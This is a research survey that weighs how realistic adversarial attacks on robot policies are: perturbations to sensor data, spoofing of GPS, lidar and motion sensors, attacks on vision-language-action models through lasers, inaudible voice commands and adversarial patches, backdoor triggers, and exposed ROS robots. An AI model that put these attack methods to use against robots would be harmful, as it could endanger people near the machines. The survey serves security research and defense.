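A false position also has to be consistent with the readings around it. Suppose the hand moves at 10 cm/s and the policy acts 20 times a second, so the hand travels 0.5 cm per step. If its true position was 40.0 cm at the previous step and is 40.5 cm now, an attacker with a budget of 3 cm could report any position from 37.5 to 43.5 cm.

| Falsified entries | Previous position (cm) | Current position (cm) | Implied speed (cm/s) |
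|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 40.5 | 10 |
| Current position only | 40.0 | 43.5 | 70 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 37.0 | 43.5 | 130 |
| Both, in the same direction | 43.0 | 43.5 | 10 |

An arm that has just received a command to move half a centimeter can't have moved 3.5 cm or 6.5 cm. Shifting both positions in the same direction implies a normal speed, but if the attack has only just begun, it contradicts the previous input, which gave the current position as 40.0 cm. The new input gives 43.0 cm for that same moment, and a program that stores its last input would detect the mismatch. To keep the inputs consistent, the attacker has to build up the offset gradually.

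Many robots also observe their speed, which adds another constraint:

change in position ≈ speed × duration of a step

If the false offset jumps by 3 cm within one step of 0.05 seconds, the speed reading has to be wrong by 60 cm/s to match. If speeds had a standard deviation of 20 cm/s, the same ε of 0.3 would allow a false speed of only 6 cm/s, so the attacker could add at most 0.3 cm of false offset per step without contradicting the speed reading. Reaching 3 cm would take ten steps, or half a second.

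The usual budget doesn't limit how quickly the false values can change. The attack on the walking robot ANYmal did include such a limit, but the attacks on the Meta-World arm did not, so the success rates for the arm may include episodes that a simple consistency check would have interrupted.

### A small ε does not mean an easy attack

The size of a change is a poor guide to how hard it is to make, although papers often present a small ε as a sign of a modest attacker. Someone who spoofs satellite positioning can shift a drone's reported position by kilometers, far beyond any budget in these experiments, without touching the drone's software, but has no way to shift 39 numbers by a few centimeters or less, each in a chosen direction. Even if each number could only go up or down by the full budget, there would be 2³⁹ combinations, about 550 billion, and the attacker would have to deliver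 the right one at every step.

The bound ε lets every sensor reading change by up to the same small amount. A physical attack usually changes a few readings by a large amount and leaves the rest unchanged. A policy can therefore be robust to perturbations within ε and still fail when someone spoofs a single sensor.

A larger ε doesn't always help the attacker, either. Yamabe and colleagues tested an attack that optimizes each step separately, with budgets of up to ten standard deviations, or one meter under the assumption above. Increasing the budget did not make the attack any better at getting the arm to open the drawer. It would be more informative to state which entries an attacker can change, how precisely, and with what delay.

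### False scenes instead of small changes

Researchers usually justify a small limit ε by saying it helps attacks avoid detection. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that for camera images this limit makes attacks both conspicuous and weak. Changing each pixel by up to 15 out of 255 brightness steps covers a street scene in visible noise but doesn't change where the pedestrians appear.

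Their attack, SHIFT, has no such limit. It generates an entire false image with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. The model first learns from recordings which image plausibly follows the last few. During the attack, SHIFT uses the victim's own estimate of future reward to steer the model toward images that lead to bad actions, and another network to steer it away from images that look unrealistic. One version, SHIFT-O, continues from the true history and edits the scene, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crosswalk. The other, SHIFT-I, continues from its own earlier fakes, so the victim sees images of an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crosswalk.

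In the video game Freeway, an undefended policy scores 34.1 without an attack. Sun and colleagues attacked a policy with a defense that tries to reconstruct the true image. It scored 29.0 under a conventional attack limited to 15 brightness steps, 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. Two detectors that compare consecutive images flagged the conventional attack but neither version of SHIFT. However, they also missed a one-degree rotation of the image, so they weren't very hard to evade.

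Sun and colleagues describe earlier attempts to link perturbations over time. Liang and colleagues (2024) considered pairs of consecutive steps but kept the limit on perturbation size. The "illusory attacks" of Franzmeyer and colleagues (2024) require the whole false sequence to be statistically indistinguishable from a normal one, which has not worked for images so far. Linking consecutive steps made little difference in Freeway, where the same attack left the defended policy with a score of 28.5 with the link and 29.0 without it.

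An attacker would like a false image to change something that matters, fit what the victim observed before, and stay close to the truth. Sun and colleagues argue that existing attacks achieve at most two of these. SHIFT-I drifts away from the truth, so a single true image arriving before the attack succeeds would expose it. SHIFT-O stays closer to the truth, but a pedestrian who vanishes between two frames doesn't fit what the victim observed before. Attacks on the arm face the same difficulty, because a sudden offset doesn't fit earlier observations and a gradual one takes time.

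SHIFT makes the false data more believable without making the attacker's access more realistic. It assumes that the attacker knows the policy and all its defenses, and receives the true state in real time. Sun and colleagues also report tests in which SHIFT attacks only a quarter of the steps. This reduces the access SHIFT-O needs, because the true image gets through on the other steps, but the attack also does much less damage in several of the games. SHIFT-I still replaces every image to keep its imaginary drive consistent, so it needs uninterrupted write access even in these tests.

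SHIFT took about 0.2 seconds to generate each false image, ten times as long as a conventional perturbation takes. Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but it yields only five small grayscale images per second, while an ordinary camera delivers 30 larger ones in color. They tested SHIFT only in video games and driving simulators.

### Why not command the motors?

An attacker who can rewrite every observation usually has code running on the robot's computer or controls its network. With that access, they can usually command the motors too, so it isn't clear why they would alter the observations instead. This is the most serious objection to treating the experiments as evidence of a threat.

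In Meta-World, overwriting the robot's commands is much simpler than falsifying its sensor data. According to the Farama Foundation's *Action Space*, a command consists of four numbers, three for the movement of the hand and one for the gripper. An attacker who can change these directly doesn't need to train a network for six hours to falsify the 39 numbers of sensor data.

An attacker with control of the motors could simply run the policy that supplied the recordings. In the results of Yamabe and colleagues, that policy scores higher than the no-box attack in nine of the ten tasks (about eight times as high for opening the window) and almost the same in the tenth, pressing a handle.

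The research literature tends to treat these options separately. For instance, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), puts attacks on observations and attacks on actions in different categories. That is sensible for sorting papers, but an intruder who had both options would compare them.

An attacker can reach some sensors without breaking into the robot's software. Sound, light and radio waves can change a sensor reading from outside, whereas motor commands normally exist only inside the robot. This is the best reason to take sensor attacks seriously, but an attacker working from outside lacks most of the abilities the simulations assume. Someone with a loudspeaker or a projector can affect only one or two sensors, with limited precision, and gets no feed of the robot's true state. A device on the camera cable can read and replace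 the whole image, but someone who has enough time alone with the robot to install one might also be able to tamper with the motor wiring.

Robots can also keep data paths separate. In the system that Nagaraja and colleagues analyze, an external camera sends images of the workspace to a server that plans the robot's actions, but the camera has no connection to the motors. An attacker who takes it over can falsify part of what the planner receives but can't send commands. The same is true of a supplier's object-tracking program if the owner has restricted which messages it may send. Without such restrictions, which are off by default in ROS 2, the objection still applies. It also applies to another part of the same system, where sensor data and motor commands travel between robot and server over a wireless link. An attacker who can alter traffic on that link may be able to alter both.

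An attacker who can command a robot's motors directly has little reason to falsify its sensor data just to get past a simple limit on speed or force. The limit applies to all commands, including those from the robot's own policy, and the attacker can stay below it. Falsifying sensor data is more useful if the robot checks where a command came from, or recalculates what its policy would have done with the same observation. It is also more useful if the limit itself depends on sensor data. Suppose a robot has to slow down whenever its laser scanner detects a person within two meters. A direct command can't lift that limit, but a false scanner reading can. If a second scanner controls the brakes through its own circuit, the attacker has to deceive that one too.

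Finally, false data may mislead the people who investigate afterwards. If an intruder commands the motors directly, the log shows an action that doesn't follow from the observation. Falsifying the observation instead makes the policy appear to have responded to its input as usual, so investigators could blame a faulty sensor or poor training. However, raw sensor data, if the robot records it, or security camera footage could contradict the false observations, and impossible motions in the observations could also reveal the falsification. An intruder who can falsify all 39 numbers in the observation may also be able to edit the log, and would then not need false observations to mislead investigators.

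These replies give good reason to worry about attackers who control one sensor or one data path, but much less reason to worry about the kind of attacker in most of the simulations, who controls everything the policy receives.

### Likely attackers and worst cases

Researchers have had the same argument about machine-learning security in general. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues argue that anyone who studies a set of attack rules as a security problem must give at least one convincing example of where the rules apply. The example should involve an existing system and an attacker with a plausible motive. They allow for research on future threats but want a bias toward real situations, and they consider a rough outline of such an example the bare minimum. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues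 similarly point out that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tricks.

Attacks on observations only partly meet this standard. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that someone might steer self-driving cars toward a particular store for profit. This example includes a system and a motive, but not how the attacker would gain control of every number that the car's policy receives, or why someone with that much control would limit the changes to 0.3 standard deviations. Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that their methods still face challenges in practical use.

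Worst-case testing is useful even when an attack is unlikely. If a policy keeps working under the most harmful perturbation within a budget, it also keeps working under every milder one, so the designer doesn't have to predict whether the cause will be a clumsy attacker, a worn encoder or a badly calibrated camera. Learned adversaries are also good at finding rare failures, as the tests on walking robots showed. And one newly discovered software flaw can make it easy for an attacker to get access that had seemed far-fetched.

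This reasoning covers only errors inside the budget, so it doesn't apply to a satellite position that is off by a kilometer. It also requires a guarantee that holds for every error within the budget, because a policy that withstands the attacks that were tested might still fail against a better one. Robust training can also make a policy worse at its ordinary task, so protecting against an attack that nobody will attempt can reduce performance without any benefit.

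The experiments are useful even though their attacker is unrealistic, but they support a narrower claim than their titles often suggest. The window-closing result gives designers good reason to distrust an undefended policy whose inputs may be wrong by a few centimeters. It is little evidence that someone will take over a factory's robot arm this way, because that depends on who can reach the arm's data and how precisely they can change it.

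## Experiments that deceive sensors from outside the robot

An attacker who deceives a robot's sensors from outside does not have to break into its software, but has less precise control over the readings. Many outside signals only block a reading or add noise to it. More precise signals shift the reading by a steady amount, and the most precise set it to a value the attacker chose. Steering a robot usually requires one of these last two effects.

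Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, sort these attacks by the kind of energy they use. Some use the kind that the sensor is built to measure, but too much of it or at the wrong frequency, as when a laser overwhelms a camera. Others use a different kind that the sensor's parts accidentally convert into a signal, as when sound shakes a motion sensor or a wire picks up radio waves like an antenna. Manufacturers mostly test sensors with ordinary signals, so datasheets rarely mention either weakness. An attacker can blind a camera without knowing its model, but attacking with sound or radio waves usually requires finding the sensitive frequency first, for instance by testing an identical device.

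### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver measures how long signals from several satellites take to arrive and calculates its position from the delays. Radio waves travel about 30 cm per nanosecond, so a signal that arrives 10 nanoseconds late adds 3 m to the measured distance. Civilian signals are faint at ground level and their format is public, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. In a "carry-off" attack, the false signals first match the true ones, then overpower them and gradually pull the computed position away. The result is a steady bias whose direction and growth the attacker can choose.

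The best-known tests took place in 2012 and 2013. In the first, a University of Texas group led by Todd Humphreys sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone from about 600 meters away. The false position drifted upward, and the drone descended to compensate until a safety pilot took over. In the second, the group steered a 65-meter yacht off course in the Mediterranean, using a transmitter on board. In both tests the vehicle moved the way the attackers wanted, which few later experiments on other sensors have achieved.

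Newer vehicles often combine satellite positions with lidar, cameras and inertial sensors. Zhang and colleagues, in their review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, conclude that this reduces the effect of satellite spoofing, which is also precise only to about a meter. A simplified filter shows how much depends on circumstances. If the lidar position has a typical error L and the satellite position a typical error G, the filter gives the satellite position this weight:

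weight = L² / (L² + G²)

With L = 0.1 m and G = 1 m, the weight is about 1%, and a false shift of 10 m moves the merged position by 10 cm. If the lidar position estimate becomes less certain, for example on a featureless stretch of road, and L rises to 1 m, the weight is 50% and the same false shift moves the merged position by 5 m.

Shen and colleagues, whose work both reviews discuss, built an attack that spoofs the satellite position at such moments, when the lidar and inertial estimates are uncertain. It pushed vehicles off the road despite sensor fusion. The attacker has to start at the right moment with errors small enough for the filter to accept, then keep spoofing continuously. Zhang and colleagues consider continuous spoofing the main bottleneck.

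### Lidar

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. A false pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds before the true echo places a surface 1.5 m too close. To add an object, the attacker has to time false pulses to match the lidar's scan. Removing an object can be easier, because a rapid stream of pulses can displace the true echoes without matching the scan exactly.

The early results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) first fed Baidu's self-driving software, Apollo, the spoofed points that the existing technique could produce. These points never created an obstacle, because a real car fills a wider angle with many more points. The researchers then tailored the false points to the weaknesses of Apollo's detection network, and the attack succeeded about 75% of the time.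 Zhang and colleagues caution that some tailored patterns of this kind exist only in simulation and that it is unclear how reliably a real laser can reproduce them.

Aiming was another obstacle, because at 110 m an error of one degree misses by almost 2 m, and the target is a small sensor on the roof of a moving car. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that no test published before 2025 had hit a target moving faster than 5 km/h. They built a roadside device that tracks the lidar by its infrared light and aims automatically. They used it to try to hide a pedestrian standing near the lane from the lidar on a car approaching at up to 60 km/h on a straight private road.

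With one recent lidar, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away. Sato and colleagues give 20 m as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting the driver's reaction. They also attacked a lidar that uses pulse fingerprinting, which means it marks its own pulses so that it can recognize their echoes. Against this lidar, the attack hid the pedestrian every time from 70 m down to 40 m at the highest speed. The results between 20 and 30 m are hard to interpret, because the software missed the pedestrian 50% of the time under attack and 51% of the time without one.

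Nothing in these tests steered or braked in response to the false data. Sato and colleagues tested that response on a small vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source self-driving program. Without an attack, it stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it drove into the car, at a top speed of 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a nonexistent wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Both tests used an older lidar with a predictable scan. The attack that removed the car from the lidar data also works on some newer lidars, but the false wall requires a predictable scan, which many newer models avoid by randomizing their timing.

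If a robot finds its position by lidar, an attacker can target its map instead of its obstacle detection. The software compares each scan with earlier ones and calculates which movement would align them best, so a false wall can distort the alignment. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot traveling a long distance, but such attacks worked best in surroundings with few distinctive features.

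*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended these attacks to busier surroundings. Earlier attacks injected a curved wall at a fixed distance, and its false cues pointed in many directions and largely canceled out. The new attack uses a flat or corner-shaped wall so the cues agree, and moves it back and forth so the errors add up. The wall has to move slowly enough that the software does not discard its points as mismatches. In simulations based on recorded drives, the share of attacks that caused a position error of at least 3 m rose from 22.8% to 87.2%. Nagata and colleagues cite an analysis showing that an error of 0.29 m can be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

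They then aimed a real laser at a lidar and an IMU mounted together on a rig, in an indoor space full of features. The attack succeeded in nearly 100% of runs against three positioning programs. Two of these merge lidar with IMU data, so fusion does not by itself protect a robot. However, the 100 runs per program reprocessed recorded sensor data with different random starting conditions and were not separate physical attacks. Success meant a position error of 3 m in any direction, and no robot steered by the false position. The attacker must also know the lidar's scan pattern, and Nagata and colleagues expect the attack to be less effective against lidars with randomized timing or marked pulses.

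An attacker doesn't need a laser to deceive a lidar. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to redirect the lidar's own beams, but only with one family of spinning lidars, at low speed and in clear, dry weather.

### Gyroscopes and accelerometers

The motion sensors in drones and small robots contain a tiny mass on springs. Sound at the right frequency makes the mass resonate, and the sensor reports motion that is not happening. In 2015 Son and colleagues used this method to crash a drone in all 20 attempts, with a small speaker mounted on the aircraft. This was a denial attack, because the attackers could bring the drone down but not direct it.

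A shaking sensor normally produces an oscillating error. Sampling can turn it into something more useful. A sensor that takes f_s readings per second reports a vibration of frequency f as if its frequency were

|f − k × f_s|

where k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. If a sensor takes 100 readings per second and sound shakes it 101 times per second, the readings rise and fall only once per second. At exactly 100 vibrations per second, every reading catches the mass at the same point of its swing, and the error becomes constant. Good sensors filter out fast vibrations before sampling, but not always completely. In the WALNUT experiments of 2017, Trippel and colleagues used effects of this kind to shape the output of accelerometers. In one demonstration, they steered a toy car by playing sound to the phone that served as its remote control.

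A slow or constant error matters because software adds up a gyroscope's turning rates to get a heading. An oscillating false rate with amplitude A and frequency f causes a heading error of at most A/(πf). At 10 degrees per second and 5 oscillations per second, the limit is about 0.6 degrees. A constant false rate of only 1 degree per second causes an error of 10 degrees after ten seconds. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that flight controllers are immune to most oscillating errors above about five cycles per second. The feedback loop can amplify a slower error, because a stabilizer shakes the device when it corrects for motion that isn't there.

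The longest range Xiao and colleagues found for an acoustic attack on sensors other than microphones was 7.7 m, and such attacks typically need an amplifier that is hard to carry. Zhang and colleagues add that an attack's result depends on background noise, shielding and how the manufacturer mounted the sensor. Flight controllers such as Pixhawk also carry several IMUs with different resonant frequencies, so one tone is unlikely to disturb them all. Acoustic attacks on current drones are possible in principle, but an attacker would have trouble keeping the sound aimed at a fast-moving aircraft.

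### Cameras, encoders and touch sensors

Blinding a camera is one of the easiest attacks on any sensor, but it gives the attacker little control. Xiao and colleagues list laser attacks from more than 10 m away with cheap, hand-held devices, although keeping the beam on a small lens at that distance often takes a fixed mount.

Downward-facing cameras on drones track the texture of the ground to measure how the drone moves, a method called optical flow. According to Zhang and colleagues, projected light or lasers can create false features that seem to stay still relative to the camera, so the software underestimates the drone's motion and the drone drifts. This works mainly indoors or at low altitude, where the projected pattern can dominate the image.

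Far less work exists on encoders and touch sensors. In 2013 Shoukry and colleagues falsified a car's measured wheel speed by placing a magnetic device close to the sensor. Researchers have also used electromagnetic interference to create false touches, though on touchscreens rather than robot fingertips. An encoder usually sits inside a joint or wheel, and Xiao and colleagues find that radio interference mostly works at close range with expensive, bulky equipment. Interference sent along a power cable has reached more than 10 m, which could matter for an arm that stays plugged in. For now, a robot arm's joint angles appear to be among the hardest readings to falsify from outside. The simulated attacks in Meta-World changed the hand position, which real arms calculate from those angles.

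### From a false reading to a wrong movement

Most experiments on vehicles test only the sensor or the detection software. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang and colleagues examined, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. If lidar spoofing removes a car from the point cloud, the car may still be visible to the camera.

An injected error also has to last more than one frame, because tracking software tolerates an object that disappears for a single frame and usually ignores one that appears for a single frame. If each frame is independent, an attack that succeeds in 90% of frames succeeds in six consecutive frames only 53% of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of trajectory prediction in which an attack on six frames in a row was much harder than an attack on one.

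Distance also makes these attacks harder. To trigger an emergency stop, an attacker must create a false object close to the vehicle, where a real object would return a dense cloud of points or fill much of the camera image. Zhang and colleagues judge that creating a false object less than 5 m away remains difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors. A moving victim views a printed pattern from constantly changing angles, so attackers optimize patterns for many distances and angles at once. This makes the patterns more reliable but harder to design.

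Production software can also behave differently from the simplified version in a laboratory. Apollo smooths the paths of other vehicles before predicting where they will go, and may make no prediction for a vehicle that barely moves. Researchers had attacked a neural network that Apollo uses only when a vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, the lane largely determines the prediction.

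Later stages can amplify errors too. A false object at medium range may not cause braking, but if it appears to move toward the vehicle, the prediction software may forecast a collision and make the vehicle brake. Zhang and colleagues tested related ideas on recorded driving data. When they switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracking software discarded the car's history and temporarily stopped predicting its path. An attacker may find a wrong label easier to produce than a precisely placed false object. But Zhang and colleagues made these changes digitally, and they call their tests proofs of concept.

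The review covers vehicles with separate programs for detection, tracking and planning. It leaves out robots in which one large network turns images into actions. Those robots may have no tracking software to discard a bad frame.

### Lasers and ultrasound against a robot arm

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested eight physical attacks on VLA models, six against cameras and two against microphones. The attacker can send signals to the sensors but knows nothing about the model. The method, called "Real-Sim-Real", starts with physical effects, reproduces them in a simulator, and then returns to a physical robot.

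For laser blinding and light projection, Lu and colleagues recorded what the attack did to a real camera and blended that pattern into simulated images. They also recorded a microphone's response to injected sound. For the other four camera attacks, they followed the effects described in earlier studies:

- A flickering laser draws colored stripes because the camera records an image line by line.
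- Electromagnetic interference with the camera's data connection changes the colors in some stripes.
- Stronger disruption of the same connection cuts out part of the image and joins the remaining pieces wrongly.
- Ultrasound disturbs the motion sensor in a camera's image stabilizer, which then blurs a sharp image.

Simulation allowed far more trials than physical attacks would have. Lu and colleagues ran four VLA models on four sets of tasks from LIBERO and tested each camera attack at three strengths. They then used the settings on a real Franka arm with a camera facing the table, another on the gripper, and a microphone for spoken instructions. After fine-tuning on an hour of recorded movements, each model had to pick up a block and move it elsewhere.

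In the table, the percentage is the simulated success rate under the strongest setting, averaged over the four sets of tasks. The second number is how many times the real arm completed its task in ten attempts.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%; 5 | 97%; 8 | 94%; 10 | 86%; 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%; 0 | 48%; 0 | 53%; 0 | 61%; 0 |
| Light projection | 39%; 0 | 93%; 1 | 91%; 1 | 84%; 0 |
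| Electromagnetic color stripes | 46%; 0 | 96%; 0 | 93%; 6 | 84%; 0 |
| Electromagnetic image cut | 2%; 0 | 66%; 0 | 76%; 0 | 76%; 0 |
| Laser color stripes | 6%; 0 | 83%; 0 | 76%; 3 | 78%; 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0%; 0 | 45%; 0 | 61%; 1 | 68%; 0 |
| Drowned-out voice | 0%; 0 | 62%; 7 | 18%; 0 | 38%; 3 |
| False voice command | 47%; 3 | 2%; 0 | 78%; 9 | 86%; 9 |

Lu and colleagues report strong agreement between simulation and reality. This is roughly true of the voice attacks, but in the camera attacks, simulation overestimated how well the models would withstand interference on the real arm. Projected light barely affected π0-fast in simulation, yet the real arm failed all ten times. With color stripes, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time in simulation and never on the arm. The physical interference may have been stronger than its simulated version, or the policies may have been fragile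 because they were trained on only an hour of data. OpenVLA completed only half of its real attempts even without an attack.

The voice attack that drowned out the instruction did the most harm when the same scene allowed several tasks, since the robot then had no other way to know which one to do. When each scene had only one task, some models could often guess it from the image. The false-command attack added an inaudible order to ignore the instruction and not move. The two π0 models mostly carried on with their tasks, but OpenVLA-OFT almost always failed because its designers had modified it to follow language more closely.

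Only the false command was meant to produce a particular behavior, keeping the arm still, but the researchers measured whether the task failed rather than whether the arm moved. The camera attacks caused the gripper to drop objects or pick up the wrong ones, and the arm to collide with things or move erratically. Any of these failures could be dangerous near people, but the attacker could not choose which one occurred.

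### Printed patches

An attacker can alter the scene instead of interfering with a sensor. If the attacker puts a printed patch on a wall, the camera records it correctly, but the policy reacts badly to the image. Strictly speaking, this isn't a state perturbation, but it has the same purpose, and the attacker needs no access to the robot's software during the attack.

*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a printed patch can redirect a robot. A small robot arm was instructed to pick up a toy bee, but the attacker wanted it to pick up a watch. With the patch on the wall, the arm picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials. An older method succeeded in 4 of 15, but with so few trials the difference could easily be due to chance.

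The new method recalculates the desired actions as the patch changes the arm's path, so the patch also works in positions the arm would not normally reach. The researchers allowed for differences in viewing angle and for the way a printer changes colors.

The arm had already learned to pick up the watch, and did so in 14 of 15 trials when instructed to. The patch therefore switched the robot between two learned behaviors, which is a weaker result than making it do something new. Patches also transferred poorly between versions of another model, InstructVLA, succeeding at most 12% of the time. An attacker would probably need the victim's own model or a close copy. Many VLA models are public, so getting one can be easy, but the patch might not work if the owner has fine-tuned the model.

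*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attack that requires somewhat less knowledge, using a patch meant to trigger a particular action whenever the robot sees it. In the black-box version, the attacker prepares the patch by sending images and instructions to the model and observing only the actions. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much of the task the attacker observes. The attacker designs a patch from the first few moments and leaves it unchanged afterward. The patch lowered success rates in simulation and on a real robot, but it is designed to disrupt the task, not to redirect it.

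Other work on patches assumes the attacker pastes them into the camera data. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), for example, describes an attacker who tampers with the image stream. Such an attacker needs write access to at least one camera, even if the patch is small.

### Four patches and a keyboard

With white-box access to the policy, an attacker can use patches for much finer control. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) attacked diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from a random one. The attack, TAKO, requires this access and uses four patches, one each for forward, backward, left and right. To make the "left" patch, the attacker searches for the pattern that causes the most leftward movement on average over many camera images.

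During the attack, a person watches the robot and presses a key to choose a direction, and the software adds the matching patch to the camera image. When no key is pressed, the robot returns to its own task. Four researchers steered the robots to targets of their choice in all 40 trials of each of four tasks. Three of the tasks were simulated, and in the fourth a real iRobot Create 3, a small wheeled robot, drove indoors.

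The patches were less reliable than this suggests. On the real robot, they pushed the planned movement in the intended direction between 75% and 97% of the time, depending on the type of policy. Even a 75% success rate would move the robot forward by an average of half a step length per step, assuming that all steps were equally long and that every failure sent it exactly backward. The operator corrected the remaining errors. When the researchers held one patch in place and nobody corrected the course, the victim drifted further and further off the intended line.

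Yin and colleagues compared this with a more conventional targeted attack. They computed the actions the victim's own policy would take if its goal were somewhere else, and trained patches to produce those actions. This attack failed in all 160 trials. In the task they examined most closely, the policy had learned to reach only one goal and planned nearly the same movements wherever the new goal was. Using simple directions avoided this problem because the attacker didn't need the policy to compute how to reach an unfamiliar place.

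TAKO comes closer to targeted control than any other physical-robot experiment here, but Yin and colleagues added the patches digitally. The patches covered a quarter of the image and stayed in the same place in every frame, which a poster on a wall could not do as the robot moves. Smaller patches still affected the planned direction, but operators found it hard to control the robot with them. The researchers leave printed patches and attacks without white-box access to future work.

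TAKO avoids one unrealistic assumption of the earlier simulations because it changes only the camera image, not the robot's measured position. Tampering with the camera cable could therefore be enough to carry out the attack.

### Vehicles and objects that mislead

An attacker can also place or move ordinary objects so that the robot draws the wrong conclusion from accurate readings. In several studies that Zhang and colleagues review, the attacker calculates a path for another vehicle that makes the victim's software predict that vehicle's movements wrongly. The attacker then has to drive the path precisely, and most of these studies demonstrate the error only in isolated frames.

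Lou and colleagues were the first to physically demonstrate an attack on prediction. They placed objects around a parked car, which caused small errors in the lidar's detection of it. The prediction software then forecast that the parked car would move, and the victim car braked hard to give way. Apollo does not normally predict the movement of parked cars, so the attack might fail there.

Attacks on planning can be even simpler. Wan and colleagues searched for places where an ordinary object makes a self-driving program brake or detour unnecessarily. The attacker needs no equipment and no access to the vehicle. The attack only makes the vehicle too cautious, but blocking it may be what the attacker wants. An attacker could probably block a delivery robot with a cardboard box in a warehouse aisle, without doing any research.

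### Triggers planted in advance

An attacker who can tamper with a policy's training data, or with a component the robot's maker buys, can plant a backdoor. The policy then works normally until a chosen object or pattern appears, when it responds with the behavior the attacker trained into it. Even a crude trigger can produce a precise result, because the attacker trained the response in advance. Researchers have built backdoors for VLA models and for lidar detectors. These experiments show what a compromised supplier could do, but they aren't evidence that a stranger with a printed sign could do the same to a robot nobody has tampered with.

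*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) argues that lidar spoofing from outside is hard to sustain against a moving robot, because the attacker has to keep aiming and stay synchronized with the scan. It instead considers malware inside the lidar that a remote signal switches on. The attacker then no longer needs to aim continuously, but someone first has to get the malware into the sensor.

### Coarse control and feedback

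The table lists the most realistic test of each approach. "Digital" means that the researchers changed the data in software.

| Sensor and method | Access | Control achieved | Best setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver, false signals | Radio range | Chosen, gradual shift of position, precise to about a meter | Flying drone; yacht at sea with the transmitter on board |
| Lidar, false or hidden objects | Clear view of the lidar | A wall added or an object removed | Car at 60 km/h for detection; self-driving vehicle at up to 15 km/h |
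| Lidar, false position | Device beside a known route | Error of 3 m or more, direction not chosen | Real sensors on an indoor rig |
| Gyroscope or accelerometer, sound | A few meters | Noise; sometimes a steady bias or chosen output | Drone with a speaker mounted on it; toy car |
| Camera, light, ultrasound or interference | Near the camera | Noise or missing parts of the image | Robot arm in a laboratory |
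| Microphone, inaudible command | Near the microphone | Chosen words | Robot arm in a laboratory |
| Camera, printed patch | Placing the patch; knowledge of the model | Choice between learned tasks in 8 of 15 trials | Robot arm in a laboratory |
| Camera, digital patch | Writing to the camera data; white-box | Four directions on command | Small wheeled robot indoors |
| Encoder or touch sensor | Very close | Little evidence for robots | Wheel-speed sensor of a car |

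The window-closing attack in Meta-World relied on fine control over 39 numbers, and none of the physical attacks comes close to that. Satellite spoofing, for instance, is precise only to about a meter, while the budget estimated earlier for the arm's hand was 3 cm.

An attacker with only coarse control can still steer a robot if they can watch it and correct the errors. TAKO's operators reached every target with four imperfect commands, and someone who gradually shifts a drone's satellite position reading can adjust the shift as the drone responds. In both cases, the signal must stay on the sensor long enough for the attacker to make those corrections. Keeping it there is usually the hard part with a loudspeaker or laser, while an intruder inside the robot's network does not have to aim.

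## Security audits of robots on sale: who could reach the sensor data

Attackers often gain write access to a robot's observations through a flaw unrelated to its sensors, such as a missing password check. For example, a delivery robot might join a building's Wi-Fi while its programs exchange ROS 2 messages without authentication. If the controller reads the robot's position from one topic and accepts any correctly formatted message there, a program on a visitor's laptop may be able to publish a false position.

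The robot's own estimator keeps publishing too, so the controller receives both true and false messages. If it uses whichever message came last, the position jumps back and forth. To replace the data completely, the attacker has to silence the true source, which usually requires running code on the robot. *Root* access, meaning full administrative rights on a computer, is the most useful to an attacker. It lets them stop the program that reads a sensor and run a substitute, unless that sensor feeds a different computer.

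GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020), an entry in an open vulnerability catalog, describes a flaw in MiR's mobile robots, which carry goods around factories and hospitals. The robots exposed all their ROS programs and topics to every network they joined, including poorly secured Wi-Fi and open wired connections. A companion entry, *CVE-2020-10270*, covers the robots' control dashboard, which had default passwords printed in MiR's manuals. Researchers confirmed the password problem on two models, and MiR said it might affect three more. An intruder could have used the first flaw to publish false sensor data or the second to log in and drive the robot.

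### Arms, surgical robots and open ROS systems

In 2018, Nicholas DeMarinis and colleagues at Brown University scanned the internet for systems running the Robot Operating System (ROS) and found more than a hundred they could reach, though not all were physical robots. With the owners' consent, they used the exposed ROS connection of one robot at another university both to read its camera and to make it move.

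An early attack on the link between a robot and a person involved the Raven II, a remotely operated surgical robot. In 2015 Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington interfered with its network connection. They could delay or change the surgeon's commands, take over the robot, or keep triggering its emergency stop. The Raven II is a research platform, not a product that hospitals buy, and the attacks targeted commands rather than sensor readings.

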